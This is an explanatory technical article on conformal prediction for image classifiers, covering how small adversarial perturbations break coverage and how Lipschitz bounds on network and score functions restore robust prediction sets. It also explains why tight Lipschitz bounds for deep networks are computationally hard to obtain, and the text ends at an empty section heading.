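# Lipschitz bounds for neural network scores and robust conformal prediction sets

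## What does a conformal prediction set promise, and how do perturbed inputs break the promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. An image classifier alone returns one label, perhaps with an unchecked confidence score. Conformal prediction gives the user a list of labels, short for an easy image and usually longer for a hard one, and lets the user limit the share of lists that miss the true label to, for instance, 10%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method starting in the late 1990s, according to Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

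Conformal prediction assumes very little about the model, but it requires new inputs to resemble the ones used to set its threshold. An attacker who alters the inputs, even slightly, can violate this requirement, and the guarantee is then lost. Restoring it requires knowing how much the model's output can change when the input changes by a given amount. The most direct measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the fact that this constant is hard to determine for a deep neural network.

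### From scores to sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set that is not used to train the model. It also uses a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits input x badly according to the model. For classifiers, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with a score of one minus the softmax output for label y. Softmax, usually the last step of a classifier, converts the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each label. If the softmax output for "cat" is 0.9, the score of "cat" is 0.1.

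The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, return every label y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and fox, the user accepts an error rate of α = 0.2, and ten calibration photographs give these scores for their true labels: 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.36, 0.55, 0.81. The rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so q is the ninth smallest score, 0.55. For a new photograph, the softmax outputs are 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox. The scores are 0.10, 0.93 and 0.97, so the set is {cat}. For a second photograph, the outputs are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04. The scores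 are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.96, so the set is {cat, dog}.

If the user had asked for α = 0.05, the rank would have been ⌈10.45⌉ = 11, but there are only ten scores. The rule would then set q to infinity, and every set would contain all three labels, making the 95% guarantee useless. The smallest α that gives a finite q is 1/(n+1), here 1/11.

### Why the guarantee holds, and what it averages over

Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. Writing C(X) for the set and Y for the true label of a new input X, the guarantee is

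P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The conformal guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool.

Because the model is frozen before calibration, the n calibration scores and the new example's true-label score are n+1 exchangeable numbers. Without ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. The set includes the true label exactly when its score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which happens with probability k/(n+1). In the example, this probability is 9/11, or about 82%. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1), so it is very close to the target when the calibration set is large.

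This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor classifier produces high scores on the calibration set, which lead to a high threshold and large sets that still achieve the promised coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random sample of the labels, just large enough to contain the true label often enough. The argument does require calibration data the model was not trained on. An overfitted model has unusually low scores on its own training examples, so a threshold taken from those scores would be too low for new inputs.

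The guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, with sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. Coverage is 90%, but the sets are useless to anyone in group B. Simply requiring the same coverage at every input does not fix this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method achieves coverage 1 − α at essentially every input, whatever the distribution of the data, then for continuously varying inputs it must include every label at every input with probability at least 1 − α. A method that ignores the input and returns all labels with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

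The promised coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With any one calibration set, the actual coverage is somewhat above or below the target, and for independent data it follows a known Beta distribution. With a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%. For the ten photographs above, the same distribution has a mean of 82% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so ten photographs are too few for reliable calibration.

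### What a small perturbation does

Suppose the first photograph, which had a score of 0.10 for cat, does show a cat, and someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. The softmax outputs become 0.40 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.05 for fox, so the scores are now 0.60, 0.45 and 0.95. With q still at 0.55, the prediction set is {dog}, which excludes the true label.

The rank argument fails here because the calibration scores come from clean photographs, while the new score comes from a photograph that somebody altered to raise its score. The new score therefore ranks near the top far more often than it would if all n+1 ranks were equally likely.

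A norm measures the size of the change δ to an input of d numbers. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker's change may have. The choice of norm matters a great deal when d is large, because a change of ε in every coordinate has an ℓ∞ norm of ε but an ℓ2 norm of √d · ε. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, d is 3,072 and the ℓ2 norm of this change is about 55ε.

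Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured how much perturbed inputs reduce coverage in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, the first paper on the subject. They calibrated standard ResNet image classifiers on clean images, using the one-minus-softmax score and a 90% coverage target, then attacked the test images with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the perturbation budget. They repeated the experiment over 50 random splits into calibration and test images.

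| Data set | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.7% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

On clean images, the same sets contained the true label the intended 90% of the time. Random variation in the choice of calibration images cannot explain the drop in coverage, because each CIFAR split had 5,000 of them, for which the Beta formula gives a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point.

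The budgets are tiny. An ℓ2 change of 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each colour value by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little over half of one of the 255 brightness steps used to store the image. On CIFAR-10, coverage under attack (27.27%) is almost the same as accuracy under attack (26.7%), so the sets gave practically no more protection than the single best guess. On the two harder data sets, where a 90% coverage target requires larger sets, they contained the true label about twice as often as the top guess was correct, but still missed it most of the time. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) also shows the coverage of ordinary sets breaking down under PGD on CIFAR-10.

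The defender could restore the guarantee by attacking the calibration images with exactly the procedure the attacker uses at test time, because the scores would then be exchangeable again. But the defender rarely knows that procedure. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how the strength of the attack in calibration relates to coverage at test time, and derives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance.

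Robust coverage is a stricter demand. In the form that Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) give in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, a prediction set is robust at budget ε if

P(Y ∈ C(X̃)) ≥ 1 − α

for every random input X̃ that always lies within distance ε of the clean input X. The attacker may know the model, the threshold and the true label, and may use a method that nobody has yet invented. Two limits remain. Robust coverage is still an average over inputs, exactly like the ordinary kind. And it assumes that the clean data are exchangeable and that the attacker respects the budget; Gendler and colleagues warn that their own sets may lose coverage if either assumption fails. A method that always returns every label satisfies the definition trivially, so the contest among methods is over the size of the sets.

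### Bounding the change in the score

An attacker removes the true label by pushing its score above q. If nobody can raise that score by more than a known amount within the budget, the defender can allow for the amount in advance, and a Lipschitz constant supplies it. For a function f with a single number as output, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest L such that

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · ‖u − v‖

for all inputs u and v. Applied to the score of a fixed label, it means that a perturbation within budget ε changes the score by at most L · ε. Subtracting L · ε from the score of the input that arrives gives a conservative score, a proven lower bound on the score over all inputs within the budget, and sets built from it have robust coverage. In the cat example, the attacker had to lift the score from 0.10 to above 0.55. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1 the score could have risen by 0.2 at most, and "cat" would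 have stayed in the set even without the correction.

A global constant satisfies the inequality for all pairs of inputs. A local constant only has to satisfy it within a given region, such as the ball of radius ε around one image, so it is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

The global and local Lipschitz constants of a function f can both be found from its gradient, which lists the slopes of f along each input coordinate. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard result that, for a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm equals the largest ℓ2 norm of the gradient over that domain. Restricting the search to a convex region gives the local constant. For an ℓ∞ budget, the sum of the absolute slopes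 replaces the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, because the attacker may move every coordinate by the full ε at once. A Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the norm, and a constant for one norm must be converted before it is used with another.

For example, the sigmoid function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, has slope f(x)(1 − f(x)). The slope peaks at 1/4 when x = 0, so the global constant is 1/4. If the input is x = 4 and the budget is 0.5, the global constant bounds the change in the output by 0.125. The curve is nearly flat between 3.5 and 4.5, where its largest slope is about 0.028, so the local constant gives a tighter bound of 0.014. The largest actual change is 0.011, which occurs when the input moves down to 3.5.

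In practice one rarely knows the exact constant, and the substitutes for it can be too large or too small. A sound bound is a number proven to be at least as large as the true constant. Luo and colleagues note that earlier literature gave the constant of the sigmoid as 1, which is a sound bound, but the exact value is 1/4. A defender who used 1 would keep the guarantee but allow for four times as much change in the score as necessary. Luo and colleagues also correct the constant for softmax from 1 to 1/2.

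An estimate of the Lipschitz constant comes without such a proof and may be too low. Squeezing the sigmoid f horizontally by a factor of 100 gives g(x) = f(100x), whose Lipschitz constant is 25. Someone who measures the slope of g at x = ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.3 and so on would get a maximum of only 0.0045, because g is steep only in a narrow band around zero that the sample misses. That estimate implies that a step of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.00045, but the step from −0.05 to 0.05 changes it by 0.99.

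Luo and colleagues check their constants with an optimiser that searches for the steepest point. It would probably find the band around zero if it started close enough, but it can still underestimate the true constant, and it can never overestimate it, because every slope it reports is the slope at an actual point. Similarly, coverage measured under PGD is only an upper bound on worst-case coverage. An attack within the budget can push coverage on CIFAR-10 down to about 27%, and a better attack might push it lower.

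## How does the accuracy of a Lipschitz bound determine the size of the prediction set?

A network outputs one raw number per label, called a logit, and a score function converts the logits into nonconformity scores. The L in the correction L · ε is therefore the Lipschitz constant of the two steps together. In practice, a defender bounds each step separately and multiplies the two bounds.

Write f(x) for the vector of logits, L_n for a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and L_s for the constant of the score function. If a perturbation δ has norm at most ε, then

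|s(x + δ, y) − s(x, y)| ≤ L_s · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_s · L_n · ‖δ‖ ≤ L_n · L_s · ε.

Massena and colleagues build their method, lip-rcp, on this inequality. Subtracting the right-hand side from the score gives the conservative score

s̲(x, y) = s(x, y) − L_n · L_s · ε,

and the robust prediction set contains every label whose conservative score is at most q.

### Why the set is robust

Let X be the clean input, Y its true label and X̃ the input that the attacker sends. The defender sees only X̃ and cannot tell where X was. But distance is symmetric, so if X̃ lies within ε of X, then X lies within ε of X̃. The conservative score at X̃ is a lower bound on the score of every input in the ball of radius ε around X̃, and X is one of those inputs. Hence

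s̲(X̃, Y) ≤ s(X, Y).

Whenever s(X, Y) ≤ q, the conservative score at X̃ is also at most q, so the robust set contains Y. Ordinary conformal prediction ensures that s(X, Y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α, so the robust set contains Y with at least that probability.

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove this for any sound lower bound on the score. The proof requires only soundness, so the looseness of a bound affects only the size of the sets.

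### Correcting the threshold instead of the score

The condition s − c ≤ q is the same as s ≤ q + c. With c = L_n · L_s · ε, subtracting c from every test score therefore has exactly the same effect as raising the threshold by c. The defender can also make the correction during calibration, by adding c to each of the n calibration scores. All of them move up together, their order stays the same, and the k-th smallest becomes q + c. With the ten photographs of the earlier example and c = 0.05, the ninth smallest score rises from 0.55 to 0.60. (Applying the correction in both places would raise the threshold by 2c for no benefit.)

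This equivalence holds only if c is the same for every input, as it is with a global constant. Suppose instead that a local bound allows a change of 0.30 for the photograph that scored 0.36, and 0.02 for each of the others. That photograph's corrected score is 0.66, which puts it above the one that scored 0.55, now corrected to 0.57, and the threshold becomes 0.66. Correcting at test time would have left q at 0.55 and subtracted a different amount from each new image's score. Jeary and colleagues therefore treat the two procedures as separate methods. Both are valid, but they give different sets, and one computes the bounds during calibration while the other computes them at test time.

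Calibration needs upper bounds on the scores, as in the proof by Jeary and colleagues. Massena and colleagues write that calibrating on the lower-bound scores gives the same result as correcting at test time, but taken literally, that would reduce the threshold to q − c and make the sets smaller than the unprotected ones. The signs reverse in papers that use conformity scores, which are high when a label fits well. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) uses such scores and admits a label when its score is at least the threshold, so calibration there needs a lower bound.

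### A bound that is six times too loose

Massena and colleagues use the score

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y − b) / T),

where f(x)_y is the logit of label y, the bias b sets the logit at which the score equals 0.5, and the temperature T sets how sharply the score changes around that point. Dividing the sigmoid's input by T turns its constant of 1/4 into L_s = 1/(4T).

If T = 0.1, then L_s = 2.5. If the network's exact Lipschitz constant is L_n = 1 and ε = 0.02, the correction is 1 × 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. This raises a calibrated threshold of q = 0.70 to a robust threshold of 0.75, so the set now includes a label with a score of 0.72 but still excludes one with a score of 0.80.

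Now suppose the defender can prove only L_n ≤ 6 for the same network. The correction becomes 0.30 and the threshold 1.00. The sigmoid is always positive, so every score is below 1 and every label enters every set. Coverage is 100% under any attack, but the sets carry no information.

The prediction sets contain every label once q + L_n · L_s · ε reaches 1, so how loose the bound can be depends on q. At q = 0.70 the bound can be too large by a factor of just under six, but at q = 0.90 a factor of two is already too much. A higher q means that the model gives more of the true labels poor scores, so a hard data set requires a tighter bound than an easy one.

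The prediction set depends on L_n and ε only through their product, so a bound on L_n that is K times too large has the same effect as multiplying the perturbation budget ε by K. In the example, the defender who proves L_n ≤ 6 and wants protection at ε = 0.02 gets the sets that the exact constant would give at ε = 0.12.

### How many labels enter

Before the sets become full, the cost of the correction depends on how many scores lie just above the old threshold. A label enters the enlarged set if its score falls between q and q + c, so the average set grows by the sum, over all labels y, of

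P(q < s(X, y) ≤ q + c).

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, define the conservativeness of a robust method as this growth in average set size. As an approximation to it they use the excess coverage, the part of the growth that comes from true labels. If F(t) is the share of true-label scores that are at most t, the excess is

F(q + c) − F(q) ≈ F′(q) · c,

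where F′(q) is the slope of F at the threshold. If half a percent of the true labels score within each interval of 0.01 near q, then F′(q) = 0.5, and a correction of 0.05 lifts coverage from 90% to about 92.5%.

Wrong labels usually matter more because there are so many of them. With 1,000 labels, if each wrong label has a 1% chance of scoring between q and q + c, the average set gains about ten labels. The defender cannot tell which images an attacker has changed, so the sets also grow on clean images. Even with networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, Massena and colleagues measured 97.4% coverage on ImageNet against a target of 90%. Their sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels.

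### Shifting the logit instead of the score

Part of the growth in the worked example comes from the score function, and the defender can avoid that part. The constant L_s = 2.5 is the slope of the score at its steepest point, where the score is 0.5. At a score of 0.70 the slope is 2.1, and it falls towards zero as the score approaches 1. Multiplying L_n by L_s applies the steepest slope everywhere. For the same reason, Luo and colleagues state that the constant of a composed function is at most the product of the constants of its parts.

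The sigmoid always rises with its input, however, so the lowest score an attacker can produce is the one at the highest logit the attacker can reach. If no logit can change by more than L_n · ε, then

1 − sigmoid((f(x)_y + L_n · ε − b) / T)

is also a conservative score. Massena and colleagues give this version in an appendix and note that it is tighter at no extra cost. It admits a label when

f(x)_y ≥ b − T · ln(q / (1 − q)) − L_n · ε.

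For the numbers above, T · ln(q / (1 − q)) is 0.085. The ordinary set admits logits down to b − 0.085, and the robust set admits logits down to b − 0.105, which is the same as raising the threshold on the score from 0.70 to about 0.74. With the bound six times too loose, the lowest admitted logit is b − 0.205 and the equivalent threshold is about 0.89 instead of 1.00. (The inequality is from the paper; the thresholds of 0.74 and 0.89 are the author's own calculation.)

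The gap between the two corrections widens as q rises. At q = 0.95, adding 0.05 gives a threshold of 1.00, so the prediction set contains every label even though L_n is exact. Shifting the logit gives an equivalent threshold of about 0.96. The full set results from how the bound was carried through the sigmoid, though a defender might blame the network's Lipschitz bound.

A loose L_n can still enlarge the prediction set under the logit shift. It lowers the lowest admitted logit by 0.12 instead of 0.02, so if most wrong labels have logits within 0.12 of the ordinary cut-off, most of them still enter the set.

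### The constants of common scores

The softmax score is harder to bound than the sigmoid score because it depends on every logit. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant of 1/2 given by Luo and colleagues holds in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, that it becomes 1/(2T) at temperature T, and that no smaller value is correct. In the ℓ2 norm, softmax comes closest to this constant when two labels each have a probability near 1/2. In a numerical check with two equal logits and eight others lower by 20, Nair measures a ratio of 0.49999995.

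Nair lists nine earlier works that assumed a constant of 1, which is sound but doubles the correction. He also cites one that reported 1/4, which is too small. If two labels are tied, T = 0.1, and an attacker can raise one logit by 0.02 while lowering the other by 0.02, the softmax output can change by almost 0.10. A defender who used 1/4 would subtract only 0.05 and lose the guarantee.

The attacker in this example gains from moving two logits in opposite directions. The largest possible change in their difference depends on what L_n bounds. If L_n · ε limits the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole logit vector, the difference changes by at most √2 · L_n · ε, and it reaches this maximum when one logit rises and the other falls by the same amount. If L_n · ε limits the change in each logit separately, both can move by the full amount, so the difference can change by up to 2 · L_n · ε. The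 table gives L_s for each case.

| Score for label y | Bound on the whole logit vector (ℓ2) | Bound on each logit separately |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the logit of y | 1 | 1 |
| Highest other logit minus the logit of y | √2 | 2 |
| 1 − sigmoid of the logit of y | 1/(4T) | 1/(4T) |
| 1 − softmax output for y | √2/(4T), about 0.35/T | 1/(2T) |

The value √2/(4T) is smaller than Nair's 1/(2T) because the score uses only one softmax output. With two labels, that output is the sigmoid of the logit difference divided by T, so its Lipschitz constant is √2 times 1/(4T). Adding more labels does not increase this constant.

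Confusing a bound on each logit with a bound on the whole logit vector can make the guarantee false. Massena and colleagues use a final layer that makes each logit 1-Lipschitz. An inequality in the survey by Luo and colleagues shows that a vector of c such logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most √c, which is about 32 for 1,000 labels. Someone who treated the whole vector as 1-Lipschitz and used √2/(4T) could therefore subtract too little. Using 1/(2T) is safe because Nair's result also holds in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any one logit.

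A smaller Lipschitz constant does not by itself make one score better than another. On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues found that ordinary sets were slightly larger with the sigmoid score (1.144 labels on average) than with softmax (1.088), probably because the sigmoid score ignores the competing logits. When they made the sets robust at ε = 0.03 on a 1-Lipschitz network, the sigmoid sets were smaller, with 1.72 labels against 2.38 for softmax. They shifted the logits directly in both cases, so the looseness of L_s does not explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the softmax correction raises the logit of y and lowers all nine others by the full amount, which a single perturbation can rarely do. These results come from one comparison on one data set.

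### Temperature and the scale of the logits

Since L_s contains 1/T, a defender can make L_s as small as desired by raising the temperature T. This does not necessarily improve robustness, because a higher temperature also brings the scores closer together and shifts the threshold with them.

In the worked example, the ordinary set admits logits down to b − 0.085 at any temperature T, because changing T does not change the order of the sigmoid scores. The table, also the author's own calculation, shows the effect of the correction L_n · L_s · ε at three temperatures, with L_n = 1 and ε = 0.02 held fixed.

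| T | L_s | q | Corrected threshold | Lowest logit admitted | Same, with L_n six times too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.9998 | 1.4998 | every label enters | every label enters |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.700 | 0.750 | b − 0.110 | every label enters |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.526 | b − 0.105 | b − 0.205 |

Raising T from 0.1 to 1 reduces the constant by a factor of ten but changes the lowest logit admitted with the exact L_n by only 0.005. At T = 1 the sigmoid is almost linear over the relevant range, so the correction is nearly identical to the logit shift, and raising T further has almost no benefit. At T = 0.01 the threshold lies on the flat end of the sigmoid, and the correction adds every label to the set even with the exact L_n.

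The bias b matters for the same reason. Yan and colleagues point out that an increasing transformation of the scores leaves ordinary prediction sets unchanged, and they use one to reduce the slope F′(q) and therefore the excess coverage. This does not raise their Lipschitz constant, because their method smooths the score afterwards, and the smoothing fixes the constant whatever the transformation was. The plain correction L_n · L_s · ε offers no such gain, because a transformation that is steep at the threshold divides F′(q) by its slope there but multiplies c by its steepest slope anywhere, which is at least as large. The product F′(q) · c can at best stay the same, which happens when the transformation is steepest at the threshold. For the sigmoid score, that means choosing b so that q is close to 0.5. The defender has to choose b and T, like the network's weights, on data other than the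 calibration set.

The network's own constant can be manipulated in the same way. Dividing every weight and bias in the last layer by 1,000 divides both L_n and every logit by 1,000. If b and T shrink in proportion, the prediction sets do not change. Readers therefore cannot judge a network's robustness from a Lipschitz constant of 0.001 unless they also know the scale of the logits.

The useful quantity is a ratio. Let t be the lowest logit that the ordinary set admits. With the logit shift, a wrong label stays out of the robust set as long as

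(t − f(x)_y) / L_n > ε.

The left side is a distance in input space, and it does not change when the logits and t are rescaled together. Suppose the logit of a wrong label lies 0.05 below t in a network with L_n = 1, and 2 below t in a network with L_n = 10. The robust set excludes the label at budgets below 0.05 for the first network and below 0.2 for the second.

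## Why is the Lipschitz constant of a deep network hard to bound when inputs have many dimensions?

To subtract L_n · L_s · ε from a score, a defender needs L_n, a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For many image classifiers, a valid bound is easy to compute by multiplying together a Lipschitz bound for each layer. But for deep networks this product can be more than a thousand times too large, and more careful methods quickly become too slow as the number of inputs and neurons grows.

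### One gradient per region

The clearest case is a network that uses the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each entry of the result. Every layer except the last then applies ReLU to each entry. Each of these entries is a neuron, which is active if z is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The inputs that activate the same set of neurons form a region. Within a region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its gradient stays the same.

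Take f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Where both neurons are active, f equals 2x₁ and its gradient is (2, 0). Where only one is active, the gradient is (1, 1) or (1, −1), and where neither is, it is (0, 0). The longest of these gradients has ℓ2 length 2, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove the general rule that the constant of a one-output ReLU network is the largest gradient norm over all its regions. For a network with several outputs and weight matrices W₁ to W_K, the ℓ2 constant is

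L = max ‖W_K · D_(K−1) · W_(K−1) · … · D₁ · W₁‖.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, and the maximum is taken over all activation patterns that some input produces.

The number of patterns depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, few enough for a computer to check them all. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With that many inputs, 100 neurons with linearly independent weights can produce every possible pattern, giving 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, regions. Further layers cut these regions into smaller ones.

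Taking the maximum over all patterns, including those that no input produces, gives a sound but looser bound. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1. Its two neurons are never active together, but the pattern with both active would have slope 2. A similar error can occur in software. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and point out that PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. They also prove that this error is impossible for almost every choice of weights.

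### Hardness results

In a network with one hidden layer and output weights of 1, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. If every combination of active neurons occurs, finding the Lipschitz constant means finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum. Picking the longest vectors does not work, because they may cancel each other out.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers of weights, because a fast method would also solve the NP-hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no algorithm can compute the constant of every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

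A bound that is 10% too large could still be useful to a defender, so the hardness of approximating the Lipschitz constant matters more than the hardness of computing it exactly. Jordan and Dimakis proved that for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of s^(1−c), for any c > 0, where s is the size of the network's description. When c is small, this factor grows almost in proportion to s. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

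For networks with three layers of weights, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard in every ℓp norm. Froese and colleagues show why with a construction that encodes a graph problem. Given a graph whose nodes have k different colours, the problem is to decide whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, in which every pair is joined by an edge.

1. Every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.
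2. The network has k inputs, one per colour. For each node of a colour, three neurons form a narrow spike that rises to 1 when that colour's input equals the node's number and is 0 more than 1/8 away from it.
3. For each connected pair of nodes with different colours, three more neurons form a spike that rises to 1 when the two colours' inputs add up to the sum of the two node numbers.
4. The network adds up all the spikes. The total can reach k + k(k−1)/2 only if the k nodes exist. Otherwise it is at least 1 lower everywhere.
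5. The network subtracts k + k(k−1)/2 − 1 and applies one more ReLU.

If the puzzle has no solution, the network's output is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. If the puzzle has a solution, the constant is positive. An algorithm that always estimated the constant to within a factor of a million could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

Froese and colleagues extend the proof that computing the exact constant is hard for two-layer networks to every ℓp norm, but their proof reveals little about how hard the constant is to approximate. With T = k + k(k−1)/2, the network they build has a constant of at least 8T² if the puzzle has a solution and at most 8T² − 8 if it does not. For k = 10, these values are 24,200 and 24,192, a difference of 0.03% that would hardly affect a prediction set.

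Enumerating all regions of a network with ℓ layers of at most n neurons takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) time, where d is the input dimension. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d at a fixed depth. The problem also remains hard for a small fixed d when the depth grows.

These theorems all concern the worst case, and a classifier trained on photographs does not encode a graph problem. Jordan and Dimakis also give an exact algorithm that takes exponential time at worst but usually much less, although they consider it unlikely to scale to large image classifiers. A defender can always compute a sound bound quickly, but if the theorems' assumptions hold, no fast method can guarantee a sound bound close to the true constant for every network.

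### Errors that multiply from layer to layer

The quick bound applies the product rule for composed functions to every layer. In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values is a sound bound for the whole network.

The following network shows what the product misses:

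W₁ = diag(10, 0.1), then ReLU, then W₂ = diag(0.1, 10).

The largest singular value of each matrix is 10, so the product bound is 100. But W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and W₂ does the reverse. The network therefore computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound is exact only if the direction that each matrix stretches most lines up, after the activation layer, with the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

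In trained networks these directions rarely line up. Scaman and Virmaux consider an idealised case of very wide layers in which every matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others. They calculate that the product is too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or roughly 100 for five weight matrices. Smaller errors also compound. If each of 20 layers makes the bound 1.5 times too large, the product is too large by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

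Scaman and Virmaux also measured the loss on networks with only two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, trained on a synthetic function. With two inputs, a search over a fine grid finds a slope close to the steepest. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their numbers.

| Layers | Product of layer norms | Steepest slope on the grid | Ratio | Ratio per activation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
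| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.10 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 2.2 |

The true slope hardly changes between four and seven layers, but the bound grows ninefold. These networks have only two inputs, so depth alone can make the bound loose, even without high-dimensional data.

A loose Lipschitz constant for the activation function also multiplies across layers. Using 1 instead of 1/4 for the sigmoid makes the bound about a million times larger in a network with ten sigmoid layers.

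Residual networks, such as the ResNets that Gendler and colleagues attacked, add the input of each block to its output, so a block computes x + φ(x). Luo and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 + Lip(φ), where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5 because it must also hold when x and φ(x) change in the same direction.

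### The size of the matrices

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 input values. Suppose the first layer is a convolution, which slides 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the image and computes an output for each filter at every pixel. The layer has only 1,728 weights, but written as a matrix it has 3.2 million rows and 150,528 columns. Storing all 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero, would take about 1.9 terabytes.

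The power method finds the largest singular value of a layer's matrix M without storing M. It starts with a random vector v, replaces v with MᵀMv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Scaman and Virmaux compute MᵀMv as the gradient of ½‖Mv‖², which standard deep learning software obtains by running the layer forwards and backwards. This makes the product bound practical to compute even for large images. The estimate approaches the singular value from below, so a defender who stops early needs to add a safety margin for the bound to hold.

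Methods that consider several layers together lack such a shortcut. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) computes a sequence of increasingly tight bounds by solving larger and larger linear programs. For MNIST images and a single layer of 100 hidden neurons, the coarsest useful program has about 1.5 million variables and the next one about 930 million. The paper reduces these numbers by using missing connections between neurons, but the example has only 784 inputs, about 1/190 as many as the photograph.

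### Steep regions that random samples miss

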